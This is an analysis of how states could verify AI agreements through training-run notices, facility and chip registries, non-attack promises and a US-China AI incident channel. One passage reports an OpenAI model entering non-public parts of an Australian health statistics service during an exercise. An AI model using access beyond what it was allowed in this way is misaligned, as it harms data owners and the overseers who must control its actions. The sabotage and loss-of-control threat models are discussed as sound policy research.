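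Iran said that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant and expected to operate it in 2011. Its letter was at least nine months early under the 1976 rule and about two years late under the modified rule. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether Iran had broken the rules even if they agreed on nearly all the facts of the plant's construction.

Iran argued that it had accepted the modified rule voluntarily, that its parliament had never ratified it, and that it could therefore withdraw. It also said it was building protected sites because of threats of military attack. The IAEA answered that the safeguards agreement allowed changes to the supplement only if both sides consented, and contained no procedure for suspending part of it. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director, said Iran was "on the wrong side of the law".

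The agency seems to have had the better argument, because a notice rule is of little use if a state can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But the agency's own legal adviser had been more careful in March 2009, six months before the disclosure. The adviser told the board that Iran was in breach of the supplement, but that it was difficult to say Iran had also broken the main agreement by following the old deadline, because the agency had accepted that deadline as sufficient for many years.

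Some of the facts were also unsettled. Satellite images showed building work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said it had first set the place aside as a general shelter. Some governments told the agency that design work on the enrichment plant had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified rule. If they were right, the notice was late even on Iran's own reading of the law. To prove it, they had to establish what Iranian officials had decided and when, which satellite images could not show.

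Iran resumed applying the modified rule under the nuclear deal of 2015 and stopped again in February 2021.

An AI agreement could easily produce the same dispute. "When it becomes known" and "before initiation" are months apart for a large training run, and a state could switch from one to the other as relations worsened. The parties could prevent part of this by putting the deadline in the agreement rather than in a supplement, and by stating that neither can suspend it alone. They would also be wise to count the notice period from the planned first day of training. That gives less warning than counting from the decision to train, but any dispute would be about a date in a log rather than about what a minister had decided.

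### How many notices a year?

The number of notices would depend mostly on the FLOP threshold. In 2025, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would exist by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> (both 90 per cent ranges). Averaged over the four years from 2025, that is roughly 25 to 75 new models a year above the EU threshold and 11 to 37 above the American one. The EU averages are slightly too high, because a couple of dozen such models already existed. Kumar and Manning also expected the number of new models to grow every year, so there would be fewer than the average in the early years and more in the later ones.

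The number of notices could differ from the number of models. A company that abandoned one run and completed another would have given two notices but produced one model, and separate notices for reinforcement learning might double the total. The American proposal, however, grouped a company's plans into one quarterly report. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, so there would have been no more than 60 regular reports a year.

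MIRI's lower threshold would produce far more notices. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes about 2,800 hours of H100 time, so at two or three dollars an hour a developer could rent the chips for less than $10,000. A threshold this low can also cover academic groups and research non-profits, as the European Commission found when it drafted its guidelines. Several of its early examples of models trained with less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP came from such groups. The Commission removed those examples and raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models.

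If 1,000 laboratories and companies each made five such runs a year, which is a rough guess, MIRI's agency would receive 5,000 notices, or about 20 every working day, each with training code to review. The staff would soon have to choose between extending most reviews and letting the 30 days run out before they had finished. If they let the time run out, a developer trying to cheat might do best to file in a busy month. The agency may still need these reports to enforce a strict ban, but two rival states that mainly want to avoid alarming each other don't need notice of a university's small training run.

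Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median was a steady 14 to 16 a year. A threshold that moves with the largest run would therefore keep the paperwork manageable, but someone would have to tell developers how large that run was, and its owner might not want to disclose this. The threshold would also rise as models improved, which is the opposite of what a ban requires.

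### A sample notice

Suppose two states had banned training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, one of the looser limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and had agreed to announce any run above 10<sup>25</sup>. In this invented example, one state sends the other the following notice on 30 January 2027.

| Item | Entry | Permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Number 14 on the sender's list of facilities | None |
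| Start | Between 1 and 14 March 2027 | None |
| Chips | 20,000 H100-equivalents | 10% |
| Length | 60 days | 15 days |
| Pretraining | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in 16-bit equivalents | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning | Up to 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, from June | 30% |

The figures are consistent, since 20,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 60 days. The notice leaves out the code, the data and the purpose of the model, and it doesn't ask for permission, so the other state's silence has no effect. A second message, 48 hours before training begins, gives the exact day. Together, the two messages give analysts a month to prepare without the sender having to know in January which day in March training will begin.

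"Start" means the first change to the main model's parameters. A pilot run needs its own notice only if it alone exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the final figures include its computation. A run resumed from a saved copy counts as the same run. If the engineers restart from scratch, the notice remains valid, but the discarded computation still counts towards the total.

The sender must amend the notice before making any change that exceeds the permitted differences, or within 48 hours if an accident forces the change. It can postpone the run without giving a reason by sending a new two-week window before the old one closes, so Anthropic's delay would have taken only one line to report. The sender must also report a cancellation, because the other side can't see for itself that no run took place. The 1988 agreement doesn't require this of a state that calls off a missile test. Two weeks after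 the run ends, the sender provides the actual dates and totals in a closing message.

A 30 per cent margin, taken from the European Commission's rule for estimates, would cover most honest mistakes. If pretraining took 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the sender would not have to explain the difference. If it took 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the sender would have had to send an amendment, and failure to do so would count as a discrepancy. The closing figures should be much more accurate, perhaps to within 5 per cent, since by then the developer can calculate them from its own records.

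These margins would be far too wide under a strict ban. Thirty per cent of this run is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to hide a dozen runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, and even 5 per cent would hide two. If the limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, the margins would be acceptable, because the whole announced run is less than a twentieth of that and would stay far below the limit even if the estimate were off by a third.

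## What would a registry of AI facilities list, and what would it give away?

A notice that a training run will start at "site 14" is useful only if the other government already knows where site 14 is and roughly what it contains. A registry would provide that information. The American rule proposed in 2024 would have made companies report their largest clusters to their own government, but the most complete design for a registry between states is in MIRI's draft treaty.

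### The MIRI draft's list

If Anyone Builds It covers every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, linked by fast cables, or working together on a task. Three servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in one building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt almost all individuals but probably cover many universities.

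Each state would have to list five things about every such cluster. The last column below is conjecture, since no state has filed such a list.

| Entry | Why another state would want it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Analysts can match the entry with a building they have photographed | The coordinates of a target |
| Chip type | It shows how fast the site could train a model | How good the country's own chips are, or which foreign ones it has managed to buy |
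| Quantity | It gives the site's capacity | The country's total computing power, once a rival adds up the sites |
| Serial numbers, where available | Inspectors can tell whether anyone has removed or swapped chips | Possibly who sold them |
| Interconnects (the links between chips) | They determine whether the chips could share one large training run | How the operator builds its clusters |

The first register is due within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, with updates at least every 90 days. Within the same 120 days, each state must move its clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can reach, for instance within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If there are still too many sites to monitor, the agency can tell the state to merge them.

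A list that is up to 90 days old will often be wrong, so the draft also requires at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within one country. The move can't go ahead until the agency has had the chance to watch it. Broken chips stay on the list until the agency certifies that they have been destroyed.

Under these rules, the agency could keep a running count of each site's chips. Suppose a site lists 20,000 chips in January. Over the next 90 days it receives 3,000, sends 500 elsewhere and destroys 100 under supervision. Its April list should show 22,400. If inspectors count only 22,000, 400 chips are missing, and the agency can identify them by serial number.

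The rules would be a nuisance in practice. On a strict reading, a technician who needs a spare chip from a warehouse across town would have to wait two weeks, because the emergency exception covers only safety and security. The first 120 days look like the weakest part of the plan, because states would be moving large numbers of chips before anyone had a reliable starting figure, and the agency supervising them would be new.

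### Fewer sites, or chips instead of buildings

MIRI sets its threshold at 16 H100s because its limit on training is so low. Other proposals set higher thresholds. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* starts regulating clusters at 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts at about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

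A registry could start higher still, at 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest site that satellites find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Even if all of them sat in sites of exactly 10,000, the registry would list only about 2,000 sites. Universities and hospitals would mostly have nothing to declare. A rival would have a good chance of noticing a missing site, whereas a state could leave hundreds of small clusters off MIRI's list undetected.

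Whether the shorter list is good enough depends on the limit it supports. An unlisted site with 9,000 H100-equivalents, running at half speed, would reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three days. It would need about seven years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>, the looser limit in some other proposals. A registry of large sites would therefore do little to help enforce MIRI's limit, but it would be quite useful for the looser one as long as the owner can't link many unlisted sites together.

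States could also keep a register of chips rather than buildings. This is feasible because few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some register of chip locations, and the MIRI draft combines one with its list of clusters.

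The main argument for tracking chips is that it would still work if dangerous models came to need far less hardware. Smaller data centres would be harder to find, but a chip with a known serial number would be no harder to follow. Theft would matter more, though, because a cheat would need to steal fewer chips.

Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents in one place could reach even 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in under two weeks at full speed.

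China also makes some of its own AI chips, so a complete register would need inspectors inside Chinese factories. An analyst worried about a particular building can't do much with a list of serial numbers. For two governments that mainly want to avoid misunderstandings, a short list of large sites seems the better place to start.

### What outsiders can check without going in

Epoch AI, a small research group, looks for AI facilities using public sources, including satellite images, earlier research, building permits and company documents. By the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, it had located about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. It was looking only for the largest sites, and an intelligence service could surely find more. The owners of 78 per cent of the chips were known from sales records, but an owner may have dozens of buildings where the chips could be.

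The cooling equipment that gives large data centres away becomes more ordinary as a site shrinks.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else the same equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

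A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Among American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres, 3 per cent have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is very unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not look unusual, and MIRI's threshold is about one-sixtieth of that size.

Electricity records also help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, just as it would need permission to fly a drone over the site.

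Of the five entries on MIRI's list, outsiders can check the location well and the quantity roughly. They can't see the chip types, serial numbers or cables inside the building. Satellite estimates of power are too rough to show whether China had understated Horinger's capacity by a tenth. That would be 8,100 H100-equivalents, almost the capacity of the unlisted site that could break MIRI's limit in three days.

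### Enough transparency, but not too much

Someone has to go inside a facility to check the other entries, and the owner may have good reasons to refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes this problem in arms control generally. Arms races are expensive, and any state could prove that it was keeping a deal by letting its rival inspect everything. The paper argues that states rarely do so because the rival would also learn how to fight them.

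A workable deal therefore has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement and the security requirement. To meet the first, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worth trying. To meet the second, it must reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to arm.

They set this out in a mathematical model. Leaving out its discount for future gains, a state will comply if

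[*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and *m* is the chance that monitors catch an attempt. *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding, *k* is what it gives up to try, and *S* is the most the other side could offer for good behaviour. The bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because monitors catch it or because it succeeds and everyone can see the result.

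Suppose that *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitors need to catch at least 33 per cent of attempts. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, they need to catch at least 59 per cent. A small increase in how fast a state can cheat therefore requires much closer monitoring. The security requirement sets a ceiling on *m*, and no deal is possible if that ceiling is below the level needed.

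Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods of history, and each has an obvious parallel in AI.

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not aircraft. Battleships were enormous and took years to build in the open, so spies could count them and no state had to admit inspectors. Aircraft factories made civilian and military planes on the same lines, and only inspectors could have told the difference. A large data centre is also easy to spot during construction, but once it is running, outsiders can't easily tell what it is being used for. This history supports a registry of large data centres, whose existence rivals can check from outside, but suggests that rules on what happens inside them would be hard to verify without inspectors.

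Britain opposed inspections in that period partly because the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. Ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A state might resist an AI registry for the same reason. If its companies had fewer working chips than its rivals thought, an honest list would weaken its position in other negotiations.

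After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at his Special Security Office. The office had been responsible for hiding Iraq's banned weapons, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons.

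An intelligence agency's computing centre could create the same problem as those palaces. The agency might refuse inspectors because it used the chips to break foreign codes, and a rival would suspect a secret training run. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem in Iraq. That is hard to accept, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might well have found other grounds for war.

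The third case is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty succeeded with a narrower method. One Soviet factory might produce both banned and permitted missiles, so American engineers designed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

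### How severe is the problem for AI sites?

According to Coe and Vaynman, the problem is worst when the controlled item is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, and when its owner keeps other secrets in the same place. A training run meets the first set of conditions almost perfectly, but whether it meets the second depends on the site. A commercial data centre that a company has already described to its investors holds many commercial secrets but few state secrets, while a military site holds both kinds.

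How much a registry gives away also depends on the country. Inspections reveal less new information in a state where journalists already report on the industry and private firms own the sites. An AI registry would therefore probably give away less about the United States than about China, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same theory to AI. It takes from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) a comparison between missile silos, which look like nothing else, and the fermenters used in biotechnology, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI clusters fall somewhere between the two. They are easy to recognise as industrial installations, but the same chips may serve researchers, customers and spies.

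Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking a single training run: how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a record of how often chips fail would show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could store such records and study them years later with better AI, so a country can't know today how much it is giving away.

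Daley is therefore pessimistic. He argues that a state that fears spying will hand over less data, which makes its rival less certain. The rival then asks for more, which increases the fear of spying. He points out that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

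Daley's remedy is "filterability", which would let the owner check exactly what information had left the building. The missile sensor worked in a similar way. An AI equivalent might report only that a site had stayed below its limit. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown that such filters work against a hostile state.

Filtering a registry is much easier than filtering live measurements, because the parties can leave things out. A rival government could receive each site's coordinates and a broad range for its capacity, as the OPCW receives broad ranges for chemical production. Serial numbers and interconnect details could go only to an international agency. Under MIRI's draft, the whole register goes to its agency, which must protect secrets, but the draft does not specify how much other governments may read. States would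 surely want that settled before filing anything.

### A list of targets

Besides exposing secrets, a registry could help an enemy choose what to bomb. This risk is hard to dismiss under MIRI's draft, which permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort and requires the attacker to publicly name the assets it is targeting. The draft also requires states to gather their chips into fewer places, which would help an attacker as much as it helps inspectors.

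Listing the largest sites would add little danger. Anyone can already look up Horinger, and if a research group can find a cooling plant on a satellite image, so can a foreign air force. The coordinates of smaller sites would be more useful to an attacker. Public researchers have located only about 15 per cent of the chips, and MIRI's registry would supply addresses for most of the rest. Details of chips and cables would also show an attacker which building mattered most. This is another reason to begin with large sites and few details.

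Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the threat of attack. They think a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI strong enough to dominate the first state, or one that might escape control. The threatened state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, attack the power or cooling systems with malicious software and, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the data centre.

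They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off, and believe it already exists. In their view, a state can't escape it by building a data centre underground. That could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

If they are right, every owner of a large data centre has a reason to show rivals that it is harmless. A state that feels threatened also has a reason to ask for proof, because sabotaging an ordinary chatbot service would provoke a crisis without removing a threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to distinguish destabilising projects from consumer services through inspections similar to those under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over the other side's territory. AI systems might one day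 do the inspecting and report only their conclusion. Hendrycks and his co-authors also advise building large data centres far from cities, so that fewer people would die in an attack.

A registry entry could show that a building belonged to a cloud company and had been open for two years, but it couldn't by itself show that a "consumer" site wasn't also being used to train new models.

The threat also gives states mixed incentives. A government would gladly tell its rivals about the sites that answer customers' questions, but would want them to know as little as possible about the one training its best model. If it listed every site except that one, the omission might help a rival find it, so the government would be tempted to list it falsely as a consumer service. Daley's argument also suggests that a state that expects a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part,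 because it would lose that advantage by giving warning.

Critics of preventive attacks also doubt that sabotage works as well as this strategy requires. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reviews strikes on nuclear sites since the 1940s and finds that they have had limited success. Attackers rarely know where everything is, and the target can rebuild. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 may even have sped up Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon. A state whose large data centre had been bombed might similarly rebuild at smaller sites that would be hard to find by satellite.

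Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly reply that they want a threat strong enough that nobody needs to carry it out. But a false declaration could direct that threat at the wrong project. Their strategy makes accurate information more valuable, but it also gives the owner of the most worrying site the strongest reason to withhold it.

### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed rivals, already exchange lists of their nuclear installations, including coordinates, every year on 1 January. They do this under an agreement in which each promises not to attack the other's installations.

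The agreement grew out of both countries' fear of attack. After the attack on Osirak, Pakistan received reports that India might bomb its uranium enrichment plant, possibly with Israeli help. Mehmood writes that in 1983 the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. India also feared an attack once Pakistan acquired American F-16 aircraft.

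*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reproduces the text, which has only three articles. The first forbids any action, direct or indirect, "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. It covers military sites as well as power stations and makes no exceptions, whereas the general laws of war protect only nuclear power stations, and only under certain conditions. The second requires each state to give the latitude and longitude of its installations every January and whenever there is a change. The third deals with ratification.

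The states don't have to describe what happens at a site, and they can't inspect each other's sites. During the talks Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement, but India thought the yearly lists made such contacts unnecessary and suspected they would lead to inspections. Akhtar and Neog write that the two countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities, careful wording that allows for omissions. The governments announce each exchange but do not publish the lists.

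India and Pakistan have reliably exchanged lists of their nuclear installations, even after their brief conflict in May 2025. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th consecutive annual exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

Mehmood found that both sides had regularly complied up to the end of 2024, in peace and in conflict. He credits the agreement with easing fears of attack and letting both armies guard their nuclear sites more cheaply. He acknowledges that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack, but concludes that they do not make either side dangerously vulnerable. Since the agreement requires only coordinates, this seems right for large, well-known sites, but less clearly so for a small site that the other side hadn't found.

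It is harder to say how much the agreement has achieved. Neither country had bombed the other's nuclear sites before 1988, and each has had its own nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The promise also didn't completely end the fear of one. In May 1998, when both countries were testing nuclear weapons, Pakistan publicly warned of massive retaliation if anyone attacked its installations, which it would hardly have needed to do if it fully trusted the agreement. The record shows that enemies can exchange target lists for decades without obvious harm, but it is weaker evidence that the lists kept the peace.

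### Could an AI registry come with the same promise?

A promise not to attack listed sites would answer part of the objection about targets. It would also give governments a reason to list their sites, because the promise would not cover undeclared ones. Neither effect requires a ban on large training runs, so the United States and China could agree on such a promise without limiting AI.

States that promised not to attack each other's AI facilities would have less to fear from breaking that promise than India and Pakistan have from breaking theirs about nuclear sites. An attack on a nuclear reactor could spread radioactive material over both countries, while an attack on a data centre would mostly destroy expensive equipment. In a war, each side would also be tempted to hit computers that were helping the other to fight. India and Pakistan included their military sites too, but fear of contamination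 and nuclear retaliation helps keep them to their promise.

The promise would have to cover hacking, which Hendrycks and his co-authors expect to be the most common form of sabotage. The Indian and Pakistani text forbids "any action" aimed at damage, which could be read to include cyberattacks, but Mehmood recommends a separate ban to remove the doubt. An AI agreement could specifically forbid malicious software and tampering with power or cooling systems. It probably couldn't forbid spying, because governments would rely on spies to check the registry.

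An unconditional promise not to attack listed sites would contradict MIRI's draft, which relies on the possibility of a strike to stop a state from building superintelligence. A state could protect a site by listing it, even if it was violating the agreement there. The drafters could instead limit the protection to sites where inspectors have access and the agency has found no violation. But the protection would then depend on the agency's judgement, and a government under suspicion would have to rely on that judgement to keep its most valuable buildings safe.

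India and Pakistan have deliberately kept their agreement small. India has repeatedly proposed extending it to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has always refused, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Akhtar and Neog think its narrow aims help explain why it has lasted, and they advise caution about adding to it. Under an AI agreement on the same scale, states would exchange the coordinates of their largest sites on a set date and promise not to damage each other's sites. Even that could take longer than the 120 days MIRI's draft allows. In December 1985, the leaders of India and Pakistan first promised in public not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their governments signed the agreement three years later and exchanged the first lists three years after that.

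## Could the US–China AI incident channel carry advance notices?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for contacting each other about AI incidents. They could also use it to give each other advance notice of large training runs, if they chose to. But neither government is known to have published anything that suggests using it for planned, ordinary work.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

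The Americans proposed the channel. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026) describes the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Americans left chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had also held their first dialogue on AI under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

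President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a summary of the results. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet, as quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

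| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI". The difference hardly matters in the summary of a state visit, but it could matter a good deal in a binding rule, because a government could argue that one of its models was ordinary AI and therefore not covered.

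Neither text defines an incident, names the offices at each end of the channel or requires anyone to send anything. Lonergan treats the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, not arms control, and points out that it has no enforcement or verification.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they were setting up a direct way to tell each other quickly about a serious incident involving their own models, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Advance notices also exist to prevent misunderstandings, but press reports of the speech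 mention no plan to announce training runs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The official Chinese account reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but it doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

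The November exchange may not have happened. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and by 5 December neither appears to have reported holding it. Officials may have met privately, or the governments might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

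### Alerts and notices do different jobs

A government sends an incident alert because something has gone wrong. It sends an advance notice so that something normal does not look wrong.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, Washington could have used an incident channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident, not an attack. An advance notice would have let Chinese analysts know weeks earlier that a particular American site would be busy that month, and they could have used that information even if nothing had gone wrong.

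An incident channel can work without any duty to use it, because each alert is useful by itself and silence usually means nothing serious has happened. Voluntary advance notices are much less useful. If China announced only the runs it chose to, an American analyst who saw an unexplained load at Horinger couldn't tell whether China was hiding a run or hadn't bothered to announce it.

The two governments would do better to use one line for both incident reports and advance notices, but give notices their own form and heading. Someone who receives a message on an incident line expects trouble, so a routine notice in the same format might cause the alarm it was supposed to prevent. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to stretch the word "incident" to cover planned training, although the governments could do so because they have not publicly defined it.

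Combining advance notices with incident alerts would also make the alerts easier to understand and believe. If an accident happened during a training run in China, American officials would already know about the run. China would then have one less reason to delay the alert, because it would reveal only the accident and not the run.

### A design for the channel

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a similar channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They present their recommendations as provisional, ahead of a longer report.

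The proposed channel would include only the two countries, which lead in AI, because more members would bring competing priorities. Use would be voluntary. Officials would exchange technical facts about incidents but would not discuss blame, share intelligence or debate AI policy. The channel would cover dangers that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and theft or misuse by criminals and terrorists. A deliberate attack by one state on the other would be handled elsewhere.

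Karson and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a planned training run. It probably also excludes the Australian case, since nobody seems to have been in danger, although a government that found a foreign model in its systems would want an explanation.

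Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, as it does for the nuclear notices exchanged with Russia. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with AI developers, would provide technical help. At the Chinese end, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. The Cyberspace Administration could also take the lead itself. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military contacts.

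They also want regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that the line and its staff are ready for one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Training notices would suit this purpose well because they would give the staff something real to send.

Karson and Koh say the channel should be able to take on more tasks later, so their design could accommodate notices. But they also want the channel to impose no enforceable commitments. The governments could keep alerts voluntary and make notices compulsory in a separate agreement, which would protect the channel from later disputes over the notices.

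### Why earlier lines went quiet

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. According to a 2024 Lawfare article, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy could only pray its telegraph messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. Leaders used the hotline in several later crises, including the Six Day War.

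The lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered in 1999, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan. Calls on a separate Defense Telephone Link require 48 hours' notice. China left that link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. It never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several related military talks in protest at Pelosi's visit.

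These weaknesses matter more for alerts than for notices. A 48-hour delay could be disastrous if a model were attacking hospitals, but would hardly matter for a training run due to start in a month. A notice can also be sent in writing, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to pick up the phone.

A long break in contact would harm notices more. If China stopped using the channel for three months over Taiwan, every Chinese run that began in that time would be unannounced. American analysts would see busy data centres without an explanation when relations were already bad. Putting the channel in civilian agencies might help, but Karson and Koh concede that political shocks could disrupt any line between the two countries.

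### What the channel would need for training notices

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, even for the planned alerts, the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send one and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes' summary of the article. The governments may have settled some of this in private, but they are not known to have published anything that answers the criticism.

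The United States and China could define a threshold for notices more easily than one for alerts. Alerts require officials to judge whether an incident is "serious", while notices could depend on a FLOP total, even if developers can only estimate it beforehand. A numerical threshold would also avoid any argument over whether a model counted as "super intelligence".

Advance notices would need a separate template. For incident alerts, Karson and Koh suggest building on existing work, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, but a form designed to describe an accident is of little use for announcing the site, dates and expected FLOP of a training run.

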